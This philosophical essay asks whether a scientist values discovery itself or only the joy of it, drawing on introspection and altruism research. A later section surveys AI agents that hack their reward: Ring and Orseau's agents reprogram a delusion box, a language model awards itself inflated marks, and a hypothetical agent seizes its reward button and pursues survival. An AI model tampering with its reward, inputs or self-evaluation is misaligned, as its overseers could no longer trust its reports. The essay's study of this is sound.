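We can grant the first premise for most scientists. The third is plausible when a scientist imagines discovery together with the joy it usually brings, but she can also imagine the two separately. Katja Grace (2016), in *How do we know our own desires?*, describes longing for something without knowing what it is. She guesses what it might be, such as a drink of water or some company, then imagines having it and sees whether the thought appeals to her. A scientist can do the same with joy without a discovery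 and with a discovery that brings no joy. If only the discovery appeals to her, she has some evidence that her feeling is for discovery itself.

The second premise is false, because she can also consider what she would choose, what she does and what she endorses on reflection. All of these can mislead her, but muflax's conclusion follows only if they give her no evidence about what she values.

In the discussion below the post, muflax adds an argument from simplicity. Human minds learn by reinforcement, so we should expect them to wirehead if they can. Mistaken introspection is a simpler explanation for people's refusals than extra machinery for valuing things in the world. But reinforcement can also give a creature desires for whatever triggers the reinforcement, as in Schroeder's theory, so valuing things in the world may not require extra machinery. One commenter argued that most of the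 universe is outside anyone's head, so it would be surprising if a person cared only about the small part inside. Muflax reasonably replied that human minds were not drawn at random from all possible minds.

The same commenter made a better point, that his beliefs about his desires are surely correlated with his desires. Suppose 90% of people who value discovery itself would say that they do, and 60% of people who want only the joy would say the same. Hearing a scientist say it then multiplies the odds that she values discovery itself by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. If the odds were even before, the probability rises from 50% to 60%, so her statement is weak evidence.

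### What people can tell by looking inward

Philosophers disagree about whether people can observe their own desires or only infer them from evidence about themselves, as *Introspection, transparency, and desire* explains. Psychologists have tested the related question of whether people know why they make the choices they do. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position when giving a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position had influenced them, nearly everyone denied it.

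Psychologists call this confabulation. *Stranger than Fiction* defines it as answering a question, without meaning to deceive, when you don't know the answer or have no access to it. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". This doubled how often they later gave certain related words, such as "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. The students could still recall the pairs, but they said they had thought of Tide because it was the best-known brand or they liked the box.

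Nisbett and Wilson think that people in these situations infer a plausible cause for their choice and report that. Curiosity is a plausible reason for doing science, and scientists often hear it praised, so a scientist might give it as her reason even if her real motive was different.

Still, the stocking study is about the causes of a choice. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who use it against introspection confuse the causes of a decision with the deciding itself. An astronomer may not know what made her curious about the age of the universe and still know that she wants to find it out. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accept that people know what they are attending to and what sensations they have, and that they know more than an observer does about their own emotions, evaluations and plans.

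This supports only part of what the astronomer says about herself. She reports a desire when she says "I want to know the age of the universe." She adds "for its own sake" to say that the desire doesn't depend on another one, such as a desire for joy. She may find the desire by looking inward, but if she finds no other desire behind it, she may have missed one.

More recent experiments suggest that people are less ignorant of their motives. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films. The options varied in nine respects, such as the size of a home or the quality of a film's plot. Participants then said how much each had mattered, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained their choices. The average correlations were 0.80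 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Decision scientists had predicted about 0.44 for the homes. Other participants, who saw all of someone's choices and earned money for accuracy, judged that person's weights less accurately than the person did, so people probably weren't just inferring their motives from their own behaviour.

These participants had an easier task than the astronomer, though, because the researchers listed the nine attributes for them, varied each one separately, and told them at the start to notice how they were choosing. The astronomer has never been given a hundred pairs of projects to choose between, with joy and discovery varying independently.

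Experiments on "choice blindness" are also weaker evidence against introspection than they first seemed. In the original version, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter then secretly handed them the other one and asked why they had chosen it. They pointed out the switch only 13% of the time, and otherwise gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) repeated this with photographs on a computer and measured people's pupils. Participants mentioned 56% of the switches at the time, and later identified more than four-fifths of those they hadn't mentioned. Their pupils also widened at switches they didn't mention. Some thought they had pressed the wrong key, and others thought the switch was part of the experiment. With pictures of faces, however, they later identified only 29% of the switches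 they hadn't mentioned.

So many of these people knew what they had chosen. But of the ten people in the first experiment who never mentioned a switch, eight admitted making up reasons for the wrong picture. People can evidently give a reason on request even when they know it isn't theirs, so a fluent account of why someone loves discovery is, by itself, weak evidence that they do.

### Imagined choices, real choices and reflection

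Asking what someone would choose is very useful because the offer can separate things that are hard to separate in life, as Stock's pill does. But people may misjudge what they would do, or refuse to accept the terms of the offer, as many did in the experience machine surveys. Nisbett and Wilson describe an example of such misjudgment. Bibb Latané and John Darley had found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when others are present. When Latané and Darley described their experiments to new participants, the participants all predicted that the presence of others would make no difference to them or to anyone else.

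Behaviour can reveal things that people don't report. In an experiment Nisbett and Wilson review, people who were afraid of snakes looked at pictures of snakes while hearing what they took to be their own heartbeat, which stayed calm. They then went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds weren't their heartbeat. Yet when asked how afraid they were of snakes, they reported no less fear than before.

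But ordinary behaviour can't tell us whether a scientist wants discovery or joy, because she nearly always expects to get both together. Suppose she chooses between projects according to

value of a project = aD + bJ

where D is 1 if she expects a discovery and 0 if she doesn't, J is the same for joy, and a and b are how much she cares about each. If every project promises both or neither, D and J are always equal, and the value is just (a + b)D. Someone who cares only about discovery (a = 1, b = 0) and someone who cares only about joy (a = 0, b = 1) will then make exactly the same choices for their whole careers. Watching either of them work late for thirty years doesn't change the odds at all.

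Some discoveries bring no joy, but they usually come as a surprise, as Michelson's did. To learn what someone wants, we need a case in which she expects, before she chooses, that joy and discovery won't occur together.

She might instead ask whether she still endorses her curiosity after careful thought. This can correct some mistakes. A scientist confused by the arguments about brain states may stop thinking that she wants only joy once she notices the confusion. But judging something to be good isn't the same as wanting it. In *Projection, Desire, and Transparency*, the philosopher Lauren Ashwell points out that people can make such judgments without seeming to themselves to have the corresponding desire. A scientist might admire pure curiosity but have very little of it.

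Thinking about one's reasons can also change what one wants. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, people who explained why they chose a face came to prefer the one they believed they had chosen, even when the experimenters had switched the faces. The effect was present minutes later but gone after days or weeks. Someone who reflects on her love of discovery should therefore wait some time before trusting her conclusion.

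### Five choices that separate the motives

Anna cares only about the joy she will get and Beth cares only about discovery, so they disagree about the pill. Suppose a third scientist, Clara, wants the pleasure of looking forward to things. She most enjoys looking forward to real discoveries and hates the thought of being fooled. All three would choose a promising project over a hopeless one.

The table gives five other choices. In the first four, the scientist waits a week and then gets what she chose. If she chose to be deceived, she then forgets choosing it. In the last, the week of looking forward is already over.

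| Choice | Anna (future pleasure) | Clara (pleasant anticipation) | Beth (discovery) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer she will work out but never hear confirmed, or a more enjoyable holiday | Holiday | Answer | Answer |
| A dull true theory, or a delightful false one that she will believe | False theory | True theory | True theory |
| A real discovery, or an undetectable fake that feels the same and comes with a good dinner | Fake | Real discovery | Real discovery |
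| A truth that she dreads and that will bring her grief, or no answer | No answer | No answer | Truth |
| A cold night at the telescope that will end in a joyful discovery, or a night in bed | Telescope | Bed | Telescope |

The holiday, the false theory and the fake discovery distinguish Anna from Beth but not Clara from Beth, so someone who refuses Stock's pill might be like Clara. Only the dreaded truth distinguishes Beth from both Anna and Clara. The cold night identifies Clara, because she has already enjoyed her week of looking forward and has nothing more to gain from the telescope.

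Real people presumably want all three things to some extent, so what their choices show depends on how much is at stake. A woman who turns down a truth that would make her miserable for years may still want it, and one who accepts it may be trying to escape the pain of wondering. The choice between a real and a fake discovery is a better test of whether someone cares about the truth at all, because she has to give up only a dinner to choose the real one.

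### Batson's easy escape

The psychologist Daniel Batson faced a similar problem in studying kindness. People who help others often feel better for it, so we can't tell from the help alone what they wanted. In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), he asks whether our ultimate goal is always our own benefit or can sometimes be another person's welfare.

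*Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (Batson et al., 1981) reports experiments in which 44 female students watched another young woman apparently receive electric shocks and could then offer to take the remaining shocks for her. A student who found this upsetting might help to stop feeling upset, or because she wanted the woman's suffering to end. If she had to keep watching, either motive would give her a reason to help.

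So the researchers let some of the students stop watching if they declined to help, while the others would have to keep watching even if they declined. Being able to stop watching would satisfy a student who only wanted to stop feeling upset, but not one who wanted the woman to be spared. The researchers also varied how much empathy the students felt, in one case by making the woman's questionnaire answers resemble or differ from the student's own.

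Macmillan's *People Help When Either Empathy or the Cost of Not Helping Is High* reports that students with little empathy helped only if they would suffer by not helping. Students with a lot of empathy helped whether or not they could easily escape. A reader of *Not for the Sake of Selfishness Alone*, a LessWrong post about the experiment, noticed that these students seemed slightly more willing to help when escape was easy, though another reader thought the difference was probably due to chance.

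This is good evidence that the students with more empathy weren't just trying to get away from an unpleasant sight. But students who leave may still feel guilty afterward, and those who stay may feel proud, so the design doesn't rule out every selfish motive. In-Mind's *Altruism* lists three obvious benefits to the helper that could explain helping without altruism. Robert Cialdini and his colleagues later suggested that people help those they see something of themselves in, which is a serious worry because the experimenters raised empathy by making the victim similar to the student. *Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) reviews the evidence and concludes that people have several kinds of motive for helping.

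A similar experiment on discovery would offer people an easy way to get the joy without the answer. Suppose volunteers spend an hour trying to find out why a local river floods in dry months, and need another tedious hour to finish. Half of them chose the question because it interested them, and the researchers assigned it to the rest. Everyone may stop, but some of them would then have to sit in a waiting room, while others could switch to an unrelated puzzle that they know from practice will give them as much joy in ten minutes as finding the answer would.

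A volunteer who wants joy should switch to the easy puzzle, but switching wouldn't help one who wants to know about the river. If the curious volunteers mostly kept working even when they could switch, while the others kept working only to avoid the waiting room, the results would match Batson's.

The curious volunteers might also be stubborn, or they might expect it to be uncomfortable to keep wondering about the river, much as Batson's students might have expected to feel guilty. The researchers could test for stubbornness by offering some volunteers the answer on a card. Those who want to know the answer should take the card, while those who want to finish what they started should refuse it. To test for the discomfort of wondering, the researchers would need something like the absorbing game suggested earlier for magic tricks.

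### The man who refused sushi

This testing would be unnecessary if people couldn't be wrong about what they want. In *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead*, Kaj Sotala (2010) claims that you can't soundly argue that someone is wrong about what they want. He was responding to Wei Dai, another forum writer, who had suggested that people who refuse wireheading might want it once they knew how it feels, and that a benevolent AI could point this out to them.

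Sotala starts from the distinction between liking and wanting. An engineer could wirehead someone so that she wanted nothing else, so that she didn't care whether it continued, or so that she enjoyed every minute and wanted it to stop. Her preference afterwards therefore depends on how the engineer did it. Sotala then imagines "anti-wireheading", in which a person feels excruciating pain but does everything she can to stay in it. She would say that she wants it, but nobody would conclude that she had been mistaken in not wanting it before. In his view, someone who tries a thing and then wants it has changed rather than discovered an earlier error.

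A commenter objected with the example of a man who doesn't want to try sushi, but loves it once a friend talks him into it and eats it all the time afterwards. We would normally say that he was mistaken about not wanting sushi, but Sotala seems unable to say so. The commenter contrasted this with a committed vegetarian who is forced to eat beef and likes it so much that he can't stop, though it causes him great distress. It seems reasonable to say that the vegetarian was right not to want beef.

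Another reader pointed out that the man who refused sushi mistakenly expected to dislike it, whereas someone who refuses wireheading usually expects, correctly, to enjoy it immensely. Finding out how good it feels therefore corrects at most an underestimate.

This saves part of Sotala's claim, because the man wanted tasty food all along and was wrong only about whether sushi was tasty. Sotala accepts that people can be wrong about what they will like. He treats Wei Dai's next example the same way. Someone prefers red ice cream to blue because they like the colour red and know nothing about the flavours, and an AI tells them they would choose blue if they had tasted both. Sotala says he would switch to blue, since the information helps him get what he already wanted. But he says he would have kept the red if he had wanted the best ice cream that wasn't blue.

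A scientist may refuse the pill because real discovery has been her best source of joy so far, in which case she should switch once she believes that the pill is better. Or she may want joy only if it comes from a real discovery, in which case learning how good the pill feels gives her no reason to take it. She can't tell from Sotala's argument which of these is true, and she could be wrong about it, so his general claim is too strong. Grace longed for something she couldn't identify, and a person who can fail to identify what she wants can presumably also misidentify it.

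Wei Dai would say that she shouldn't be so sure until she has tried the pill, because she can know that a pleasure is the best possible without knowing how good it is. Suppose she tries it once, waits until every effect has worn off, and asks for more. We could ask her why. If she says she always did science for the joy and had no idea there could be so much of it, she is like the man with the sushi, and we have some evidence that she wanted joy all along. If she says she no longer cares whether her theories are true, the pill has probably changed her. Her explanation could be a confabulation, so we would want to check it against what she said and did before she took the pill.

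### Whether the desire for pleasure is better known

Muflax's questions apply equally to a hedonist, who could be asked how he knows that he values pleasure and isn't mistaken about it. When he thinks about a massage, he has a good feeling, and perhaps he confuses this feeling about a predicted pleasure with caring about the pleasure. If this reasoning undermines the scientist's claim to value discovery, it also undermines the hedonist's claim to value pleasure.

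Muflax says that intentions seem to come out of nowhere and that the reasons for them appear afterwards, so it's best to ignore the reasons people give. But "I did it for the reward" is also a reason people give. *The limits of introspection*, another LessWrong post, uses Nisbett and Wilson's work to suggest that we make up our goals and preferences as we go along. If that were true, there might be no fact about whether the scientist really wanted discovery, or about whether she really wanted joy.

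The hedonist might reply that pleasure is different because he can feel it, and he can indeed be surer of pleasure than of discovery. The astronomer whose planet was really a pair of background stars couldn't tell from her experience alone that she had discovered nothing, whereas a man enjoying a massage can hardly be wrong that he is enjoying it. But being sure that he has pleasure doesn't show that pleasure is what he wanted, just as a man can be surer of the coin in his hand than of a cheque in the post and still want the cheque more.

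People may not know their own pleasures and pains perfectly, either. *Magic on the Menu* describes a version of the choice blindness experiment in which shoppers tasted two jams, chose one, and then explained their choice while tasting what they thought was the same jam again. The jars had a compartment at each end, and the experimenters had turned them over, so the shoppers were tasting the other jam. According to Grassi and colleagues, the results with tastes and smells were similar to those with faces, though some of the shoppers may have noticed and kept quiet. In a study that Nisbett and Wilson review, people who had been given a poor reason for accepting a second round of electric shocks reacted less physically and learned better during the shocks than people who had been given a good reason, but they didn't report significantly less pain. Either the shocks did hurt them less and they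 didn't report it, or their physical reactions weren't a good guide to their pain.

Even so, we have better evidence that people want pleasure for its own sake than that they want discovery for its own sake, because pleasure is easier to separate from the things that usually accompany it. Someone who buys diet cola knows that the sweet taste comes without sugar, and buys it again the next day. Scientists rarely get the chance to choose discovery without the joy that usually comes with it.

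A psychological hedonist would have to know that he wants pleasure for its own sake and that he doesn't want knowledge, friendship or anything else that way. He would need to rely on introspection, imagined choices, behaviour and reflection, as a scientist does when she says she wants to know how old the universe is.

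## Artificial agents that seek reward and agents that seek knowledge

Both sides in the dispute about wireheading use artificial agents as test cases, because we can sometimes know what such an agent ultimately wants from the formula that defines its goal, which we can't do with a person. Muflax argues that a mind that learns by reinforcement ought to wirehead if it can, and that human minds learn this way. People on the other side describe machines whose goals concern something outside the machine.

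One such machine would be enough to refute a popular argument for the discovery pill. The argument is that since all valuing happens in the brain, what people value is a state of the brain. If this inference were valid, it should hold for any mind, including a computer whose goal is stored as numbers in its memory.

In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions in response to what it observes. A program "wants" something if it picks the action it predicts will bring about the most of that thing, whether or not it feels anything.

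### Paperclips and estimates of paperclips

A commenter on muflax's post used paperclips as his example because he thought people are less silly about them than about morality. His machine lists its possible actions, uses its model of the world to predict how many paperclips each would lead to, and takes the action with the highest number. One possible action is to rewrite its own estimate to show a gigantic number of paperclips.

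Suppose that building a factory would produce 1,000 paperclips, while rewriting the estimate would produce none.

| Action | Paperclips that would exist | What the estimate would show |
|---|---|---|
| Build the factory | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rewrite the estimate | 0 | 1,000,000,000 |

The commenter's machine maximises the first column, so it builds the factory. Its model of the world includes its own memory, and the model correctly predicts that changing a number there won't make any paperclips. A machine that maximised the second column would rewrite the estimate. The two machines differ only in which column they maximise. They could agree about every entry in the table, and both would do all their calculating with internal states.

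Muflax accepted that a machine of the first kind is possible, but thought it would be more complex and expensive than a "paperclip-thermostat" that runs purely on feedback. He also asked why anyone should think humans are like the first kind. The commenter answered that a machine that couldn't tell its imagination from reality would be incapable of abstract thought. This objection may apply to some thermostats, but a machine that goes by the second column could know that there are no paperclips.

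Muflax made a similar point with fonts. Muflax can tell hundreds of monospace fonts apart but doesn't expect to find fonts among the things muflax ultimately values. Likewise, an agent must distinguish paperclips from its estimate of them to care about the paperclips, but it can do so and still care only about the estimate. Muflax also pointed out that caring only about the estimate is a less demanding design and would have worked well enough on the savannah, where nobody could manipulate their own reward circuits.

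### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines which goals would lead an agent to deceive itself. Its agents are variations on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable world that fits what it has observed, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the best expected result. No real computer could run AIXI, but theorists can use it to study what an agent would do if it were extremely good at achieving its goals.

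Ring and Orseau put a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. Whatever the world sends to the agent's sensors passes through the box first, and the agent can program the box to change it in any way. At the start, the box changes nothing. Ring and Orseau then considered four agents.

| Agent | What it wants | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A high reward number among its observations | Yes, to set the number to its maximum |
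| Goal-seeking | To observe, as soon as possible, whatever counts as reaching its goal | Yes, to show itself those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | To predict its next observation correctly | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out as many possible worlds as it can | Not consistently |

The reinforcement-learning agent gets a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Let P be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and r the average reward it expects without the box. If it tries to use the box, it can expect at least P, since the reward is always 1 when the box works. If it doesn't, it can expect at most Pr + (1 − P), even if we generously assume that a world without a box would always pay the maximum. Using the box is therefore better whenever

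P > 1 / (2 − r)

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 from ordinary life will use the box once it is more than about 67% sure that the box exists. If it expects 0.9, it has to be about 91% sure. In either case, an agent that keeps exploring will eventually be sure enough.

The goal-seeking agent can also cheat, even though it has a goal and not just a number to increase, because Ring and Orseau define that goal in terms of what it observes. If the goal is to see a picture of an undiscovered planet, the agent can have the box show it one, which will usually be quicker than building a telescope.

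The prediction-seeking agent suggests that understanding the world involves more than predicting it. The agent learns about the world at first, since good theories make good predictions. But once it believes there is a box that lets it control its inputs, it can predict better by feeding itself something monotonous.

The knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, has a reason to leave its sensors alone. It learns most from observations it didn't expect, because those rule out the most possibilities. When it reads a message that it has programmed the box to send, it learns at most that the box works. It can learn more from observations of the outside world, which can show which of the many possible worlds with a box it lives in. Ring and Orseau offer these results as arguments, not full proofs.

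Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement-learning agent to a drug user, but note that this agent can still think clearly and receive information because it only has to replace its reward. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to blind themselves to the world, which Ring and Orseau think is closer to the human case.

The agents also behave differently when the environment can damage them by altering their code, which Ring and Orseau consider in a second set of arguments. A reinforcement-learning agent with a box already gets all the reward it can, so it only has to plan for staying intact. Under certain assumptions, it behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is survival. Similarly, a far-sighted human wirehead would arrange to be fed, unlike Niven's miner, who starved. The prediction-seeking agent faces a conflict, because it needs to observe the world to stay safe but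 makes mistaken predictions whenever it does. The knowledge-seeking agent becomes somewhat more timid, but it doesn't pursue survival alone, because staying alive doesn't in itself teach it anything.

### An agent in front of a noisy screen

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the argument for the knowledge-seeking agent's good behaviour assumes the box can't generate random observations. If it could, the agent might use it to surprise itself for ever.

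This is a flaw in the agent's goal, and it can be exposed without a random box. Suppose the world contains an untuned television. The agent can't predict the next pattern on the screen, so each pattern is the kind of improbable observation it is looking for. It could watch the screen indefinitely without learning anything about the rest of the world. *AIXIjs* (2017) describes how to build such a trap by adding a rich enough source of noise to the agent's surroundings.

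The trap works because an observation can be improbable for two reasons:

probability of an observation = Σ (credence in a hypothesis) × (probability of the observation if that hypothesis is true)

An agent may be uncertain because it doesn't know which hypothesis is true, or because the world is random even though it knows the truth. Without randomness, only the first kind of uncertainty is possible, so looking for surprises is a good way to learn. The early knowledge-seeking agents can't tell the two kinds apart when the world is random.

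Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, repaired the goal. Their agent wants information gain, which is the amount by which its uncertainty about the world falls:

information gain = Ent(beliefs before) − Ent(beliefs after)

Ent stands for entropy, a measure of how widely the agent spreads its belief over hypotheses. The agent's entropy in bits is −Σ w log₂ w, where w is its credence in each hypothesis. An agent that thinks a hidden object is equally likely to be in any of eight places has an entropy of 3 bits. If it looks and rules out four places, its entropy falls to 2 bits, so it has gained 1 bit of information.

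Now suppose the same agent can also watch a screen that shows one of 1,024 patterns at random, and it knows that they are random. Each pattern has a probability of 1/1,024, so seeing one gives 10 bits of surprise. An agent that seeks surprise will watch the screen, because it gets 10 bits from every look, while the search for the object can give it only 3 bits in all. An agent that seeks information gain will search for the object, because the patterns don't change its beliefs and so give it no information gain.

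Orseau and colleagues show that their agent doesn't count noise as information, avoids traps it could never escape, and learns to predict the results even of actions it doesn't take. The repaired goal resembles the "learning progress" account of human curiosity, in which people are drawn to whatever is improving their understanding of the world.

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, built simplified versions of these agents and put them in small mazes. An agent could sense only whether there were walls next to it. Each maze had a dispenser that usually gave 100 points to an agent standing on it, and an agent lost a point for each step it spent elsewhere. In one run, the agent that sought information gain found the dispenser early, ignored it and kept exploring. By step 440 it had seen more than 90% of the maze.

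In another set of runs, the agents were given the layout of the maze and only had to find the dispenser. Once they had found it, there was nothing left to learn. The agent that sought information gain then wandered at random, while the agents that sought surprise stayed at the dispenser, because it gave out points irregularly and nothing else in the maze was unpredictable. To an observer, the agents that stayed would have looked as if they were seeking the points.

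A goal of information gain isn't quite the same as a goal of discovery. Information gain depends on how much the agent's beliefs narrow, and misleading evidence can narrow them around something false. An agent that could edit its own beliefs could also reduce its uncertainty to zero by making itself certain of anything at all. This would be like taking the discovery pill, but without the joy. Orseau and colleagues' agent can't do this, because it changes its beliefs only by applying the rules of probability to what it observes. If it could, its choice would depend on the exact wording of its goal, as with the paperclips, and on whether that goal valued any fall in uncertainty or only a fall that came from observing the world.

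### Goals that refer to a model of the world

Most people want many things besides knowledge, so we also need to know whether an agent with a more ordinary goal would refuse the box. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, argues that it could. He gives the example of his own dogs, which he can't see or hear at the moment but believes are in the kitchen, resting and reasonably happy. He cares how they are and judges this by his mental model of the house, so he has a reason to avoid delusions that would make the model wrong. Watching a film doesn't count as such a delusion, because it changes only his picture of a make-believe world.

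Hibbard's artificial agents first learn a model of the world from what they do and observe. Each agent's goal includes a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", and the agent looks for the part of its model that fits the description. It then rates its options by what the model predicts about John Smith, not by what its sensors will show.

In his first example, the world consists of three on/off switches. The agent can see two of them and tries to guess the position of the third. The switches follow a fixed pattern, except for a 1% chance of a random slip at each step. The agent can also make its sensors show whatever it likes, but it would gain nothing by this, since it scores only when its guess matches the hidden switch. The agent would also lose track of the pattern, because after 100 steps without looking there is about a 63% chance of at least one slip. It can work out the third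 switch as long as it watches the other two, so it leaves its sensors alone.

Hibbard's agent seeks accurate observations only because they help it guess the switch. He admits that without random slips, an agent that had learned the pattern would no longer need its sensors, and so would have no reason to protect them. An agent can therefore refuse to wirehead without valuing knowledge for its own sake. Some scientists may likewise turn down the discovery pill only because they need true theories for medicine or engineering.

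He also admits that he gives examples, not a general proof, and that his method fails if nothing in the agent's model fits the description in its goal. In a short later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) adds that the agent needs an accurate model, but that people with inaccurate models have simpler problems than wireheading. For example, a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself trying to dry his hair.

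### Whether every machine's goal is really inside the machine

A sceptic can say that Hibbard has moved the problem without solving it. The agent's memory holds both its model of John Smith and the procedure that checks whether he is healthy. The agent succeeds when this procedure returns "yes". Curing John Smith is one way to get a "yes", but the agent could also alter the procedure or feed it false data. The sceptic says that these solutions also count as success for the agent, and that programmers who dislike them have to add special rules to prevent them.

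The best reply to this compares the agent with a program that searches for a whole number that solves an equation stored in the computer's memory. Suppose that printing a certain number would set off events that altered the stored equation so that the number became a solution. The program will still reject this number, because it doesn't solve the current equation. In the same way, an agent that checks its plans against the goal "John Smith is healthy" will reject a plan to alter the checking procedure if it predicts that John Smith will stay ill.

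As the sceptic says, the procedure has to return "yes" before the agent acts, but what it evaluates is a prediction about John Smith. Similarly, the astronomer's belief about the age of the universe is about the universe, even though the belief is in her head.

His point about false data is harder to answer. Many states of the world can look the same to an agent, and if it can't tell a healthy John Smith from a convincing imitation, it may be satisfied with the imitation. But an agent that plans to deceive itself usually knows, while it is planning, whether it will produce the real thing or the imitation. The scientist considering the pill is in the same position.

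The reply is also easier to accept for a program given a complete description of its world than for one that has to learn about its world as it goes. Engineers who want a machine to raise the temperature of a room, and not just the reading on the thermometer, have to build that difference into its goal. Nobody in these discussions claims to have a general method for this. The sceptic can therefore still say that most machines people actually build will wirehead, but not that wireheading is inevitable.

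### Wanting the button or the wire behind it

Ring and Orseau define their reinforcement-learning agent as one that wants reward, so it plans ahead and picks whatever it expects to bring the most. Many real systems learn from reward without being defined to seek it, and the AI researcher Alex Turner has argued that an agent trained this way needn't want reward. When a reward arrives, the training procedure strengthens whatever produced the agent's latest behaviour, and the agent may not know the reward exists. A robot rewarded for each rock sample it brings back could end up wanting rock samples rather than reward. Something similar may be true of people, if Schroeder is right that the brain's reward system makes other things count as rewards.

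Turner's argument leaves open what a trained agent will want, and the agent could come to want the reward itself, particularly if it understands how its training works. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain's learning systems with AI safety in mind, took up this question in a 2025 discussion. Suppose an agent gets a reward whenever somebody presses a button on a wall, and a wire behind the wall connects the button to the agent's reward circuit. Byrnes expects the agent to end up wanting people to press the button, and to seize control of the button if it can. But it won't necessarily want to break open the wall and short-circuit the wire. It could understand the wiring perfectly, and have a drawer full of similar buttons in the basement, yet still care only about this button.

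If the agent did short-circuit the wire, it would get the reward and learn to want to do it again. Byrnes agrees that agents can get hooked this way, but he argues that an agent can't get hooked just by understanding how the wire works, because it judges the plan by the values it already has. He says he'd like to think he is pretty smart, but he doesn't want to take highly addictive drugs.

The reader Byrnes was talking to thought this was very delicate. In the reader's view, a stupid agent would enjoy videos of someone pressing the button, a slightly cleverer one would care about the real button, and an even cleverer one would notice the wire and start to care about that. Byrnes replied that an agent that keeps learning would get no reward from the videos and would soon find out that they weren't the real thing. He compared it to a depressed woman who puts on the jazz she has always loved,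 finds that it does nothing for her, and doesn't bother to try again. The two still disagreed about whether a cleverer agent would come to care about the wire. The reader took people's reluctance to use cocaine as a sign that evolution, rather than their own learning, had attached them to the real world. Byrnes took it as a sign that learning from reward doesn't make people want whatever produces the most reward.

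For the astronomer, finding things out corresponds to the button, and the joy she gets from it corresponds to the reward. An electrode could produce that joy directly, just as a signal sent along the wire could produce the reward without the button. Byrnes's argument explains how rewards could have taught her to care about finding things out, and why knowing about the electrode needn't change what she cares about. It doesn't show that she actually came to care about it this way.

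### Experiments with systems that can affect their own reward

If Byrnes is right, a system should be much more likely to exploit its reward if it finds a way to do so during training. Recent experiments fit this prediction. In Africa and Ting's study of language models (2025), a model rewarded according to its own marks gave itself very high marks for very poor summaries. Metoyer's agents (2026), which were not language models, could reset their artificial needs throughout training, and hardly any of them learned to open the door.

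These results don't refute Turner's argument, but they make it look less reassuring for engineers, because training can produce this behaviour whether or not the system wants reward. A language model may mark its own work generously because training has strengthened generous marking, as it might have strengthened the use of short words. Or it may give high marks because it has worked out that they bring reward.

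A further experiment could help separate these explanations. After training, the researchers would tell the model that low marks now bring reward, check that it had understood, and look at the next marks it gave, before any further training. A model that wanted reward should switch to low marks, while one that had only acquired a habit should keep giving high ones. The test isn't perfect, because a model might also switch if it generally goes along with what it reads.

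### Which kind of machine a person resembles

The paperclip machine and Hibbard's agent make it very hard to defend the claim that any mind must ultimately value its own internal states. Muflax can accept this and still ask why we should think humans are like those machines. Part of muflax's case was that valuing things in the world takes extra machinery, which we shouldn't assume without evidence. Aslanides and colleagues' programs count against this to some extent, because their knowledge-seeking agents learn about the maze and plan a route in the same way as their reward-seeking one, and differ only in the formula for utility. Once a mind can predict the world and make plans, a goal other than reward may need very little extra machinery. But Aslanides and colleagues could type in a new formula, whereas human goals come from evolution, learning and culture, which may have produced a reward-seeking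 creature more easily.

A person can resemble more than one of these machines. Someone who refreshes a news page all evening is a little like the agent in front of the noisy screen, but may return the next morning to a research problem that is unlikely to surprise them for months. The commenter who described the paperclip machine said he values both his inner world and the outside one. He enjoys fiction but isn't thrilled by the idea of spending the rest of his life with nothing else.

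As far as anyone knows, the machines also lack the pleasure that hedonists think matters most. So the use of the box by Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent to maximize its reward is no evidence that people want pleasure. A hedonist can say that an agent that passes up 100 points to look at the rest of a maze gives up nothing it could enjoy, while a scientist who refuses the pill does give up pleasure.

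## Whether any of these reductions supports hacking reward

A scientist who refuses the discovery pill gives up a lot of pleasure. Someone who thinks her values reduce to brain states may tell her that refusing is irrational and that she ought to wirehead. The strength of his argument depends on which of the four claims he means, because each needs different extra premises to support that conclusion.

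Suppose the reduction is only the realisation claim, that a person's valuing discovery is a state of her brain. This helps to explain how wireheading is possible, since an electrode can change a brain state. But it would justify wireheading only if people also satisfied a value by producing a suitable state in their own brains. Worry is a brain state too, and we don't think people deal with what worries them just by changing that state. A woman who finds a lump in her breast could end her worry with a tranquilliser, but she sees a doctor because she is worried about the lump.

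If he means the origin claim, that she came to value discovery because it gave her pleasure, he also has to assume that whatever gave rise to a desire can satisfy it. But two people might move in together to save on rent and be married ten years later, and neither would accept a cheaper flat as a replacement for the marriage. He might argue instead that she should drop a desire with such a lowly origin because it has no authority. But dropping it wouldn't give her any new reason to take the pill, and her desire for pleasure has an equally lowly origin.

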